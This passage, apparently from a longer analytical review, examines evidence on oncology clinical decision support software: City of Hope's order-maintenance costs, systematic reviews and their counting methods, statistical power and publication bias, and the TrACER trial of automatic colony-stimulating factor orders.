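*Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* (Bosserman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how City of Hope tried to solve this problem across its sites in four states. Its doctors use ClinicalPath, a commercial program that recommends treatments, and then order them through Beacon, the cancer module of the electronic health record. Hospital staff have to build each Beacon order, including its drugs, doses, tests and supporting medicines.

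Beacon held 1,100 orders for standard treatments but lacked 326 that doctors needed to follow ClinicalPath's recommendations, so a doctor could accept a recommendation and find no order for it. Staff ordered about 35,500 treatment plans a year and had to build or modify 7,500 of them (21 percent) for individual patients. One pharmacist built the same myeloma order ten times in a few months. These custom orders sometimes omitted emergency medicines or the standard drugs for nausea.

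City of Hope appointed a part-time medical director and a clinical pharmacist to run a maintenance programme. A governance committee meets every quarter, and teams for each disease usually meet monthly. To add an order, a disease team supplies the clinical content, a software analyst builds it, and a doctor, nurse and pharmacist check the result. The hospital's pharmacy committee then has to approve it before it goes live. Staff must also review every existing order at least once every two years. The estimated annual work, once the backlog is gone, looks like this:

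| Task | Orders per year | Pharmacist hours | Software analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build new orders | 220 | 880 | 1,430 |
| Make requested changes | 200 | 300 | 800 |
| Review existing orders | 750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,170 | 2,680 | 3,730 |

The pharmacists spend more than half of their time reviewing existing orders. The plan calls for 6.5 full-time posts, including project management and other technical work. Bosserman and colleagues put the cost at $1.9 million over 14 months to clear the backlog, then $1.1 million a year. These figures exclude the cost of ClinicalPath and the time City of Hope's doctors spend helping to update it.

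These figures come from a business case for more staff, and some of the supporting estimates are weak. Pharmacists spent an estimated 36 to 59 hours a month building or modifying orders, based on order records. Yet pharmacists at the main Duarte site alone estimated that better maintenance could free 17 to 25 hours a day. The count of 7,500 improvised orders is stronger evidence of the problem than either estimate.

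Other US centres had similar backlogs. Pharmacists at Thomas Jefferson University's cancer centre reviewed their first 375 treatment orders and found that 311 needed updating. The US Oncology group reviewed 511 orders, found that it could remove or merge 51, and had to edit the rest.

### How low use hides an effect

Low use makes a tool look weaker in a study than it is when someone opens it. Suppose that 70 percent of treatment decisions follow a guideline without a tool, and 80 percent do when the doctor uses it. The true effect per use is 10 percentage points. If doctors open the tool in 30 percent of cases, overall adherence is

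0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73 percent

and a comparison with clinics that lack the tool shows a gain of only 3 points.

The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. Investigators need about 290 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gain. They need about 3,550 in each group for a 3-point gain, and more if they assign whole clinics rather than individual patients. A trial planned around the effect when the tool is used will therefore probably miss the smaller effect across all patients.

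Kouri and colleagues suggest that low use helps explain the small effects of decision support across medicine, although they acknowledge that it is still unclear how much results would improve with more use. Only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise met their criteria reported use. When one of the other 388 found no benefit, readers usually cannot tell whether the advice failed or hardly anyone saw it.

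For a hospital deciding whether to install the tool as it stands, the relevant figure is 3 points. Dividing this by 0.3 gives a 10-point effect for the cases in which doctors chose to open the tool, but only if the tool has no influence when it is closed, and doctors may remember its advice from an earlier patient. If doctors already open it where it helps most, the effect of using it in every case would be smaller than 10 points. Comparing opened with unopened cases is also unreliable, because the two groups may differ in difficulty, as they may have in the study of improper OncoDoc2 use.

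### When leaving a tool closed is reasonable

Doctors may also ignore a tool because it adds little to their decisions. At City of Hope, doctors enter between 30 and 100 percent of their treatment choices in ClinicalPath, depending on the site. Doctors in community clinics, who see many kinds of cancer, routinely use it to confirm their decisions, while many specialists don't rely on it. This fits the earlier test in which Watson hardly changed the choices of breast cancer specialists but greatly changed those of other oncologists. Senior doctors who say a system would be more useful to juniors may therefore be right.

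City of Hope also pays doctors for entering their choices, whichever treatment they select, because it wants the data. The payments vary by site, which may explain some of the difference in use. They also give specialists a reason to enter their choices, which raises the usage figure even if the specialists take no advice.

The time a tool takes also matters. If it adds five minutes to each consultation and changes one decision in 20, doctors spend 100 minutes for each changed decision. Sparing a patient unnecessary chemotherapy justifies that time, but switching between equally good drugs does not.

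This defence of non-use is strongest when the doctor knows the tool and has judged case by case whether to use it. It applies poorly to the Dutch decision aids. All the eligible men had at least two suitable treatments, so differences between patients can hardly explain why one hospital gave the aid to 2 percent of them and others to more than 80 percent. Most of the men who went without the aid never had the chance to decide whether it was useful.

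## 2019 to 2023: what the systematic reviews found and why they disagree

Four systematic reviews of decision support in cancer care appeared between 2019 and 2023. Two report improvement in almost every study. A third reports no significant change in patients' health and rates every study at serious or critical risk of bias. The fourth review's findings fall between these. The reviews cover studies from much the same years, so most of the disagreement comes from their rules for choosing and counting studies.

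*A systematic review of clinical decision support systems for clinical oncology practice* (Pawloski, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) covered tools of every kind, from order checks to symptom questionnaires. The thesis *Supporting Clinical Decision Making in Cancer Care Delivery* (Beauchemin, 2019) covered only tools for choosing a treatment. Klarenbeek and colleagues left out simple systems. *Evaluation of clinical decision support systems in oncology* (Nafees, Khan and colleagues, 2023) updated the earliest of the four.

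| Review | Question | Years covered | Studies admitted | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawloski and colleagues | Do tools for diagnosis, treatment or supportive care improve outcomes? | 1995–2016 | Any that measured clinical or patient-reported outcomes, costs or care delivery | 24 | 23 improved |
| Beauchemin | Do tools for choosing cancer treatment help? | Up to 2019 | Prospective studies | 10 | Results varied, with a trend toward benefit in process and patient outcomes |
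| Klarenbeek and colleagues | Do mid-level and complex systems improve quality of care? | 2000–2019 | Randomised, controlled or before-after studies | 9 | Process outcomes and adherence improved, clinical outcomes did not change significantly |
| Nafees and colleagues | What effect do digital tools have in oncology? | 2016–2022, plus the 24 earlier studies | Comparative studies of tools in live use | 43 | 42 improved, 34 significantly |

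The two most favourable reviews are not independent, because 24 of the 43 studies in the review by Nafees and colleagues came from the earlier review by Pawloski and colleagues. Subtracting the earlier results from the later total shows that all 19 new studies reported an improvement. The one study that did not report an improvement was in the earlier review.

All nine studies in Klarenbeek's review also fall within the years that these two reviews covered. Five appeared between 2001 and 2012, and four in 2017 or 2018. Publication dates therefore cannot explain why the reviews reached different conclusions.

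### Which tools and which studies

Half of the studies in the 2019 review by Pawloski and colleagues, 12 in all, tested electronic chemotherapy ordering and showed fewer prescribing errors, drug safety events and interruptions to work. Nafees and colleagues list 13 such studies among their 43, so their update added about one. Klarenbeek and colleagues excluded simple systems and so left out most order checks, the tools for which a fall in errors is the most convincing evidence of benefit.

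Another eight of the 43 studies concerned tools that collect symptoms or other reports directly from patients. These tools can affect how a patient feels without changing the choice of cancer treatment, for example by alerting a nurse to severe pain between appointments. A separate review, *The effects of cancer clinical decision support systems on patient-reported outcomes*, covers 15 studies of symptom assessment and interactive patient education. Effects on overall symptom distress were mixed, but most of the tools reduced patients' scores for worst and usual pain. All nine studies in Klarenbeek's review, by contrast, concerned tools intended for doctors. A review that includes patient questionnaires can therefore find a benefit to patients that a review of guideline software misses, without either review being wrong.

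The reviews included studies with more similar designs than their inclusion rules suggest. Most of the 24 studies in the earliest review compared care before and after a system was introduced, with no separate control group. Klarenbeek and colleagues said they excluded studies without controls, but they accepted patients from the earlier period as controls, and all nine of their studies had a before-after design. The nine do not include the randomised trial of Adjuvant! or the cluster trial of OncoDoc2. Klarenbeek and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion from similar evidence because they rated its quality and assessed patients' health separately from other outcomes.

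None of this evidence concerns agreement with tumour boards (concordance). Nafees and colleagues required tools to be in use for live decisions, and Klarenbeek's three outcome types do not include concordance. The many retrospective studies of Watson for Oncology therefore did not affect either review's conclusion.

### Pain, follow-up and cost

Two of the nine studies tested software for treating cancer pain. Bertsche and colleagues (2009) compared 50 patients treated before a hospital introduced such software with 50 treated afterwards. The software applied the World Health Organization's rules for pain treatment. On admission, before the software could have had any effect, treatment departed from the rules in 80 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second. At discharge the figures were 74 and 14 percent. Klarenbeek and colleagues call this a 60 percent reduction, but the difference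 is 60 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about four fifths.

Patients' pain was about the same with the program as before it. On the fifth day, the average pain score at rest was 2.4 before the program and 2.0 with it, and during physical activity it was 4.0 in both groups. This may be because doctors without the program also adjusted the drugs until the pain eased, but in ways that departed from the rules. The study may also have been too small, at 100 patients, to detect a modest improvement.

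Christ and colleagues (2018) studied 62 hospital patients with cancer who were already used to opioids, 30 before a new tool was introduced and 32 after. The tool, which was part of the electronic record, identified patients who needed a pain assessment and displayed their latest and highest scores. Nurses assessed pain 12.0 times in the first 24 hours with the tool and 7.4 times without it. Treatment followed the guideline for 46.9 percent of patients with the tool and 40.0 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Klarenbeek's discussion mentions this result but later gives prostate cancer as the only exception to a pattern of better adherence, which contradicts it.

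The lack of a significant difference in pain scores in this study is hard to interpret. Patients in the later group arrived with more pain (7.4 versus 6.3) but averaged less over the first 28 hours (4.2 versus 4.9). The tool may have helped, but people who arrive with unusually high pain scores also tend to improve more than others, whatever their treatment. The extra assessments could also have lowered the average without any change in patients' pain, if nurses took many of them soon after giving a painkiller.

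Verberne and colleagues (2012) tested a program for following up patients after colorectal cancer. It tracked CEA, a substance in the blood that can rise when the cancer returns. It also assigned each patient to one of three follow-up intervals and wrote the letter. They calculated that following 200 patients for five years would take clinicians 1,067 hours without the program (64 minutes per patient per year) and 380 hours with it (23 minutes).

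The saving is worthwhile only if the program does not miss cancers. Doctors found metastases in 13 percent of the 61 patients without the program and 9 percent of the 184 with it. They operated to remove metastases with the aim of a cure in one patient without the program (1.6 percent) and seven with it (3.8 percent). These numbers are too small to show whether follow-up became better or worse. Klarenbeek's table also gives a median of no visits to the surgeon without the program and three with it. This is hard to reconcile with a lighter workload, and the two figures may be reversed.

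The fourth study, by Jackman and colleagues (2017), compared the cost of care for 160 patients with advanced lung cancer treated before the Dana-Farber cancer centre introduced a clinical pathway with that for 210 treated afterwards. The pathway was a web-based program that selected the best-fitting course of care at each point. The adjusted cost of the first year after diagnosis fell from $69,122 to $52,037. The confidence interval printed for the $52,037 does not contain that figure and must include an error, but unadjusted costs fell by a similar amount, from $64,508 to $48,515. Median survival was 10.7 months before and 11.2 after. The pathway may have steered doctors away from expensive drugs that added little, but changes in prices or in the mix of patients could also have lowered costs.

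### Nine positive studies or none

The remaining five studies are the two on OncoDoc and OncoDoc2, one on guideline software in the Lorraine region of France, and two on colony-stimulating factors, drugs that raise the white-cell count during chemotherapy. The next table gives the results of all nine studies as Klarenbeek and colleagues report them.

| Study | Patients or decisions | Improved significantly | No significant difference | Risk of bias |
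|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoDoc, breast cancer | 127 | Adherence | Recruitment to trials | Critical |
| Lorraine software, breast and prostate cancer | 907 | Adherence in breast cancer | Adherence in prostate cancer | Critical |
| OncoDoc2, breast cancer | 316 | Adherence | – | Critical |
| Bertsche, pain | 100 | Adherence at discharge | Pain on day 5 | Critical |
| Christ, pain | 62 | Frequency of assessment | Adherence, pain relief, pain scores | Critical |
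| Verberne, colorectal cancer | 245 | Clinicians' workload | Metastases found and removed | Critical |
| Jackman, lung cancer | 370 | Cost | Survival | Serious |
| Colony-stimulating factors, lung cancer | 1,857 | Use of the drugs | Fever with low white cells | Serious |
| Colony-stimulating factors, breast cancer | 4,001 | Use of the drugs | Fever with low white cells | Serious |

The apparent conflict between the reviews is mostly a difference in what they counted. If one significant improvement of any kind makes a study positive, all nine studies in Klarenbeek's review are positive, a higher rate than the 42 out of 43 in the most favourable review. But none of the six that measured patients' health found a significant improvement in it.

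Only two of the six studies, both on pain, looked for a direct benefit to patients. Together they had 162 patients, or 2 percent of the 7,985 in the review. The other four tested whether care could become cheaper or less intensive without harming anyone, so an unchanged clinical outcome would be a success. Klarenbeek's finding on clinical outcomes therefore provides little evidence about whether guideline software helps patients live longer.

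Looser definitions of a patient outcome lead to the opposite problem of counting results that are not changes in health. Kruse and Ehrbar (2020), in *Effects of Computerized Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed all areas of medicine and counted positive medical outcomes in 22 of 36 articles and negative ones in none. The benefits they list include more patients agreeing to screening, more adolescents reporting information about themselves, and better handling of missing entries in pain diaries. These may be useful, but none is a change in health. Another entry, labelled "improved efficacy", is a finding about a drug, which trial investigators stopped giving early because it was linked to twice as much heart failure as the alternative.

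### What the quality ratings leave standing

Klarenbeek and colleagues used ROBINS-I, the Cochrane tool described earlier, and rated six studies at critical risk of bias and three at serious risk. Using GRADE, they rated the certainty of evidence as very low for the same six studies and low for the same three. GRADE is meant for all the results on one outcome together, but they applied it to each study separately, so the certainty ratings repeat the risk-of-bias ratings.

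Cochrane advises leaving studies at critical risk of bias out of any synthesis, but Klarenbeek and colleagues kept all nine studies in theirs. Without the six at critical risk, the review would have no evidence that software improves guideline adherence, because all five studies of adherence are in that group. It would also lose both pain studies, along with the only direct tests of benefit to patients. The three remaining studies are American before-after studies, one of the lung cancer pathway and two of colony-stimulating factors. They support a narrower claim, that software was associated with lower costs or less use of a drug, and the researchers detected no harm.

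A result can still be correct when the study has a critical rating for risk of bias. In the Bertsche study, adherence at discharge rose so much, and the two groups were so similar on admission, that the program probably caused much of the increase. But the rating doesn't estimate the size or direction of the bias, so a reader has to judge each study individually.

### The flaw in counting votes

Vote counting gives every study equal weight. In a tally of Klarenbeek's nine studies, the Christ study with 62 patients would count as much as the breast cancer study with 4,001, and a gain of half a percentage point would count as much as a gain of 24. Bias makes the problem worse. If hospitals tend to buy software when their error rates are unusually high, errors will probably fall afterwards even if the software does nothing. More studies of that kind would add favourable votes without making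 the conclusion more reliable.

A simple calculation shows how surprising it is that 34 of 43 studies were significant. A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. If every tool worked, the expected share of significant results would equal the studies' average power, which would have to be about 34 ÷ 43, or 79 percent. If a fifth of the tools did nothing, those studies would still produce a significant improvement by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. The others would then need an average power of 98 percent, because

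0.2 × 0.025 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.79

If the studies had low statistical power, luck is unlikely to explain how many found significant results. If each of the 43 studies had a 50 percent chance of a significant result, the probability of 34 or more significant results would be about 1 in 12,000.

Klarenbeek's studies had a median of 316 patients or decisions. With two equal groups, a study of that size has a 54 percent chance of detecting a rise in guideline adherence from 70 to 80 percent. Effects in controlled trials are usually smaller than that. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials from all areas of medicine, with about 1.2 million patients, and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average, from a typical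 starting level of 39.4 percent. The median oncology study would have about an 18 percent chance of detecting such a gain. An 80 percent chance would require about 1,135 patients in each group, and only one of the nine studies had that many in both.

Some oncology studies did have enough power. The gain with OncoDoc2 at Tenon was 14 points, and a study of that size would detect such a difference about 95 percent of the time. Studies of electronic ordering can count thousands of prescriptions, which makes even small changes detectable. Most of the 43 studies may therefore have had high power and tested tools that worked. But large effects would have to be the norm in oncology, whereas only a quarter of the trials in the meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues achieved gains of 10 points or more. High power also makes before-after studies more likely to detect changes that the software did not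 cause.

A study with more outcomes has more chances to look positive. Even if a tool has no effect, each outcome has a roughly even chance of improving, so at least one of five unrelated outcomes will improve 97 percent of the time. Requiring statistical significance helps, but with ten unrelated outcomes the chance of at least one significant improvement is still about 22 percent. In the Christ study, one of the seven results measured after the tool's introduction improved significantly. A review would count the study as positive if it required only one such improvement, but negative if it required them in at least half of the results.

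Kwan and colleagues measured how much this kind of choice can affect the result. When they used only the largest improvement from each trial instead of all the eligible results, the average gain rose by almost half, from 5.8 to 8.5 points.

Vote counting can also miss a real benefit. Suppose pain software does help, but each of two small studies has only a 20 percent chance of detecting the benefit. The probability that both find nothing significant is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Klarenbeek's conclusion about direct clinical benefit has this weakness because it comes from two small studies, even though the review is far more careful about quality than the others.

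### Studies that never appeared

Publication bias could produce a record like the one Nafees and colleagues describe even if most studies had low statistical power. Suppose researchers carry out 113 studies of tools that help slightly, and each study has a 30 percent chance of a significant result. About 34 would have significant results. If all of those are published but only nine of the other 79 are, a reviewer would find 43 studies, 34 of them significant, and would not see the 70 unpublished ones.

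Nobody knows whether so many unpublished studies exist. The conditions for publication bias are present, because a hospital that installs software and sees no change has little reason to write a paper about it. Before-after comparisons also often use routine records and are not publicly registered, so an abandoned one may leave no trace. Beauchemin called decision support for cancer treatment "understudied or under published". If few people have studied the tools, the published results are a small but possibly fair sample, but if people have studied them without publishing, the sample is probably too favourable.

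Across medicine generally, Kwan and colleagues found that trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 points larger than bigger trials did. Publication bias could explain this, because small trials need a large effect to reach significance and those without one may go unpublished. But small trials may also take place in enthusiastic clinics that give the software more support.

Selective reporting occurs within a published paper, as when researchers measure ten things and report only the four that improved. They can do this without stating anything false. Readers can spot the omissions if a protocol was published before the study. Klarenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out selective reporting or publication bias. Their separation of outcomes offers some protection, because they looked specifically for clinical results instead of accepting whichever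 result a paper emphasised.

### No significant difference and no effect

When a result is non-significant, chance could plausibly explain the difference, but there may still be a real effect. The confidence interval shows which effects the study rules out. In the Christ study, 14 of 32 patients had their pain under control after 24 hours with the tool, compared with 10 of 30 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 points worse to 34 points better with the tool. The study therefore does not establish that the tool has no effect on pain.

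The Bertsche result is more informative but does not rule out a benefit. If the published p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of averages, it implies an effect on pain at rest between about 0.6 points worse and 1.4 points better. The average score without the program was only 2.4, so an improvement of 1.4 would more than halve it.

In the Lorraine study, adherence rose by 9.3 points in breast cancer (from 77.8 to 87.1 percent) and by 3.2 points in prostate cancer (from 86.7 to 89.9 percent). Only the breast cancer gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the software worked better there. The researchers suggested that decisions about prostate cancer are less complex, which may be true. However, the confidence interval for prostate cancer runs from about 4 points worse to 10 points better, which includes the gain seen in breast cancer, so the software may have worked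 equally well in both.

The same caution applies when an unchanged outcome is good news. Klarenbeek and colleagues write that the lung cancer pathway cut costs without compromising survival. Even if 300 of the 370 patients had died by the end of the study, the confidence interval for the ratio of death rates would extend roughly a quarter in either direction. Survival was slightly longer after the pathway was introduced, so there is no sign of harm. But showing that a cheaper treatment is as good requires stating in advance how much worse survival would be acceptable, then recruiting enough patients to exclude that difference. The colorectal study's results are also imprecise, since they are compatible with the program finding anywhere from 13 points fewer metastases to 6 points more.

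Studies can also find better care but no change in survival because they average the survival benefit over all patients, including those whose treatment did not change. At Tenon, adherence rose by 14 percentage points. If following the guideline prevented death within five years for 5 in every 100 patients whose treatment it changed, mortality across all patients would fall by 0.14 × 5, or 0.7 percentage points. If five-year mortality was 20 percent to begin with, a trial would need about 50,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. The true benefit per patient could be larger or smaller, but studies of a few hundred patients are too small to detect it.

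Trials from other areas of medicine also suggest that clinical effects are small. Kwan and colleagues found a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points across 30 trials that reported results such as blood pressure control, hospital readmission or death. The middle half of the trials ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. These trials are better evidence that large clinical benefits are uncommon than Klarenbeek's two pain studies, but the evidence is indirect for oncology because a missed blood pressure target usually does less damage than the wrong chemotherapy.

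### Would a good trial have scored any better?

Klarenbeek and colleagues caution against discarding these results too quickly, because they believe that even a well-designed randomised trial would be rated low certainty if its users could not be blinded. Under the Cochrane guidance, lack of blinding alone would normally lower the rating only to moderate.

Real trials give their claim even less support. Kwan and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be generally low in the trials they assessed, even though doctors could see whether they were receiving advice. They reasoned that the electronic record shows whether a doctor ordered the recommended care, which leaves little room for opinion and makes it nearly impossible to lose track of the result. The main fault they found was that 18 of 113 trials that assigned doctors or clinics analysed the patients as if they were independent, which the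 reviewers could correct themselves.

Their argument is weaker for pain, which only the patient can report. But if a trial assigns whole clinics to use a program or not, investigators could keep the patients and the people who collect their scores unaware of the assignment, even though the doctors know.

Trials of decision support might still earn a low rating for other reasons. The results that Kwan and colleagues pooled varied much more than chance would explain, and differences between the systems and settings did not account for the variation. The top quarter of gains ranged from 10 to 62 points. Reviewers can lower the certainty for this inconsistency, and lower it again if a trial measures adherence when the question is survival. Investigators can address both problems by running more trials and measuring patient outcomes. Lack of blinding also cannot explain the ratings of Klarenbeek's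 nine studies, none of which was randomised. Assigning clinics at random would have addressed their most serious weakness, even if every doctor knew about the software.

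## 2016 to 2025: what happened when decision support was tested in randomised trials

Two of the three best-rated studies in Klarenbeek's review concerned software that advises on colony-stimulating factors, drugs that lower the risk of infection during chemotherapy. In both, doctors used the drugs less and infections did not clearly increase. American researchers tested advice on the same drugs in a cluster randomised trial called TrACER between 2016 and 2020 and found no improvement. These studies cover a narrow subject, but they allow a rare comparison of observational and randomised results on nearly the same question.

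### A drug doctors can give too often or too rarely

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes fewer neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. Fever in a patient with too few neutrophils is called febrile neutropenia, and it can lead to sepsis. Colony-stimulating factors make the marrow produce neutrophils faster. *Risk of febrile neutropenia in breast cancer chemotherapy despite the prophylactic use* explains that the long-acting form needs only one injection after a round of chemotherapy.

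Estimates of the risk of death from febrile neutropenia differ. Ramsey, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Guideline-Informed Clinical Decision Support System Intervention*, the main report of TrACER, put it at 10 to 20 percent. *Real-World Use of Granulocyte-Colony Stimulating Factor in Patients with Breast Cancer* reports that 20 to 30 percent of patients with the condition need hospital treatment and up to 10 percent of those die, which implies an overall risk of no more than about 3 percent. Patients who survive may have their later chemotherapy delayed or reduced, which can make it less effective.

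Guidelines base the decision mainly on the chemotherapy regimen. *Real-world evaluation of supportive care using an electronic health record text-mining tool* (Van Laar, Gombert-Handoko and colleagues, 2022) gives the thresholds. Patients should receive the drug if their regimen causes febrile neutropenia in more than 20 percent of cases. If the figure is 10 to 20 percent, they should receive it only when other risk factors bring their own risk above 20 percent. Age over 65 is one such factor, which would count in favour of the drug for the invented 66-year-old. Guidelines advise against routine use if the figure is below 10 percent.

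Doctors have given the drug both more and less often than these rules recommend. Underuse exposes patients to avoidable infections. *Granulocyte colony stimulating factor use and adherence to clinical practice guidelines* found that only 38.2 percent of women in Puerto Rico on high-risk breast cancer regimens between 2009 and 2015 received the drug as recommended. The odds of receiving it as recommended were about a seventh as high for women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as for women with private insurance.

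Overuse of colony-stimulating factors (CSFs) costs money and gives patients a drug they are unlikely to benefit from. MDedge's *Decision support tool appears to safely reduce CSF use* quotes an estimate that 26 percent of CSF uses in lung cancer depart from guidelines. Thomas Smith, a professor of oncology at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in the same article that such drugs are an important source of revenue for many practices. Advice alone may therefore do little to reduce overuse.

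### The insurer's programme

Adeboyeje, Agiro and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing overuse of colony-stimulating factors in patients with lung cancer receiving chemotherapy*, studied an online tool that estimated a patient's risk and recommended for or against colony-stimulating factors. In the states that introduced the tool, the share of lung cancer patients who received these drugs fell from 48.4 to 35.6 percent. Klarenbeek and colleagues listed this as a before-after study of 1,857 patients, but Adeboyeje and colleagues also followed 1,610 patients in states without the tool, where the share hardly changed, from 43.2 to 44.4 percent.

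In this design, called difference-in-differences, the researchers subtract the change in the comparison states from the change in the states with the tool, which removes any trend that affected both. Simple subtraction gives a fall of 14 percentage points. The paper's estimate, adjusted for patients' risk factors, is 8.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 14.7).

The comparison states matter even more for infections. Febrile neutropenia rose from 2.8 to 4.3 percent in the states where doctors had the tool, but it also rose from 3.1 to 5.1 percent in the states where they did not. Klarenbeek's table gives only the first pair of figures, so a reader might conclude from it that withholding the drug had harmed patients. Abiy Agiro, one of the researchers, still cautioned that the study did not establish that the reduction in the drug's use was safe.

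The result is stronger than the label "before-after" suggests, but it assumes that use would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups of states. Use started higher in the states that adopted the tool, and unusually high rates often fall on their own.

The second study, also by Agiro's group, covered breast cancer. Klarenbeek and colleagues report that use fell from 74.9 to 68.5 percent among 4,001 patients, while febrile neutropenia rose from 5.0 to 5.5 percent. They again list only the states with the tool. The direction of the result is clear, but its precision is uncertain because the confidence interval they give for the fall in use, 4.7 to 6.0 points, excludes the raw fall of 6.4 points and is far too narrow for the reported p-value of 0.006.

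### Automatic orders in 32 clinics

TrACER assigned 24 community cancer clinics to a new ordering system and eight to usual care. The clinics enrolled 2,946 patients starting chemotherapy for breast, colorectal or non-small-cell lung cancer. The system automatically added a colony-stimulating factor to orders for high-risk regimens and left it out of orders for low-risk ones. Doctors could override either default. Five clinics still used paper, so their printed forms had the same defaults.

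Another 13 clinics already had automatic orders of this kind, and the investigators followed 719 patients at these clinics as a separate, non-randomised group. Patients on intermediate-risk regimens took part in a separate comparison, and the main results cover those on low-risk and high-risk regimens.

| | Planners' assumption for usual care | Usual care | New automatic orders | Clinics with existing orders |
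|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who received the drug | 40% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| High-risk patients with febrile neutropenia | 25% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Low-risk patients who received the drug | 17% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Low-risk patients with febrile neutropenia | – | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

None of the four differences between the randomised groups was statistically significant, and all were the opposite of what the software was meant to achieve. Ramsey and colleagues could not explain why high-risk patients received the drug less often with automatic orders. Doctors had to remove the drug from the order deliberately, and no type of patient or regimen stood out among the removals. The national guideline moved several regimens into lower risk groups during the trial, which may have led some doctors to doubt the automatic orders and remove the drug.

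### Little room to improve

The planners designed the trial to detect a rise from 40 to 75 percent in use of the drug among high-risk patients. But use was already 95.8 percent in the usual-care clinics, so even a perfect system could have added only 4.2 percentage points, a limit known as a ceiling effect.

TrACER enrolled its first patient in 2016, but its planning figures came from an earlier study by Ramsey, *Colony-Stimulating Factor Prescribing Patterns in Patients Receiving Chemotherapy for Cancer* (2010), whose patients were diagnosed between 2002 and 2005. Prescribing had probably improved in the meantime, helped by publicity for the guidelines and by easier ways of giving the injection at home. The clinics had also volunteered, perhaps because they were already interested in these drugs.

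Usual care already included some decision support. Most high-risk patients had breast cancer and received dose-dense chemotherapy, which gives the drugs at shorter intervals. Ramsey and colleagues note that these regimens typically include a colony-stimulating factor as standard. Many usual-care doctors may therefore have selected a regimen that already contained a colony-stimulating factor, which is largely what the new system was meant to achieve. The trial shows that another layer of automation added nothing in these clinics, but standard orders may still be useful.

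The low infection rate caused a similar problem. Investigators need about 150 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in febrile neutropenia from 25 to 12.5 percent, but they would need about 1,080 in each group to detect a halving of the 4.2 percent rate that actually occurred. TrACER had only 308 high-risk patients with infection data in its usual-care group.

### A trend that could pass for an effect

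During the trial, adherence to the guidelines increased in the usual-care clinics for both high-risk and low-risk regimens, even though those clinics had not changed their ordering systems. If one of them had introduced decision support halfway through and compared its prescribing before and after, it would probably have attributed the increase to the software.

The longer trend could have misled researchers even more. Earlier American studies found that 18 to 58 percent of high-risk patients received the drug, compared with about 90 percent in TrACER. The studies covered different clinics, so the change within any one clinic may have been smaller. But a hospital that installed software around 2010 could still have seen use double between 2005 and 2016 for reasons unrelated to the software.

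This is direct evidence from cancer care of a weakness that the systematic reviews could describe only in general terms. It does not show that the favourable before-after studies were wrong. OncoDoc's first study, for example, compared two decisions by the same doctor about the same patient, so a trend over several years could not have affected it.

### What 1,259 patients were worth

TrACER also had less statistical power than its size suggests, because patients at the same clinic tended to receive the same treatment. The design effect described earlier measures this loss. The 32 clinics had 1,259 high-risk patients, or about 39 per clinic. The planners assumed an ICC (the similarity between patients at the same clinic) of 0.02, which gives a design effect of 1 + (39 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.76. The 1,259 patients would then provide as much information as about 715 independent patients. The ICC for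 prescribing turned out to be 0.14, so the design effect was 1 + 38 × 0.14 = 6.32 and the patients provided only as much information as about 200 independent patients.

Doctors in a clinic share prescribing habits. Among the clinics with the new orders, the share of high-risk patients who received the drug ranged from 49 to 100 percent, with a median of 94. Infections depend much more on the individual patient, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) for infections was only 0.003. For that outcome, the same patients provided as much statistical information as about 1,130 independent patients.

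Enrolling more patients at each clinic would hardly have helped. With an ICC of 0.14, a clinic can contribute no more information than about seven independent patients (1 ÷ 0.14), however many it enrols. The 309 high-risk patients at the eight usual-care clinics provided about as much information as 50 independent patients, and the most those clinics could have provided was about 57. Adding clinics, particularly to the smaller group, would have solved the problem.

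Ignoring the clustering would have changed the conclusion. An ordinary comparison of 89.2 with 95.8 percent, which treats every patient as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.0005, and a reader would conclude that the software had made prescribing worse. Ramsey and colleagues used a model that allowed for differences between clinics and got a p-value of 0.21. A few clinics with unusual habits could easily have produced the gap.

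At the favourable end of the confidence interval, the system would have raised use among high-risk patients from 95.8 to roughly 97 percent, and at the unfavourable end it would have lowered use to about 73 percent. The data therefore rule out any large improvement in clinics like these but leave open the possibility of harm.

### Why the two programmes differed

The insurer's programme differed from TrACER in more than the lack of random assignment, so that lack may not fully explain why the insurer's tool looked effective. MDedge explains that the tool was part of preauthorisation, the process by which a doctor obtains approval before giving a treatment. A doctor who ignored its advice had to consider whether the insurer would pay. In TrACER, a doctor could change the order without any such consequence.

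The insurer's programme was also aimed at overuse, which was common. Nearly half of the lung cancer patients were receiving the drug, while Smith suspected that only 10 or 15 percent needed it. In TrACER's usual-care clinics, only 5.5 percent of low-risk patients received it, so there was almost no overuse to reduce. The insurance study counted any use within six months, whereas TrACER counted only preventive use in the first cycle of chemotherapy, so the insurer's figures would be higher even if care were identical.

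The studies therefore differ in what doctors stood to lose, how much their practice could improve and what the researchers counted, as well as in random assignment. Anthem, the insurer that funded the lung cancer study, also employed Agiro through a subsidiary. The reported fall in use may still be real. Control over payment may work better than a default on a screen, especially when a practice earns money from the drug.

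### Where automatic orders did change prescribing

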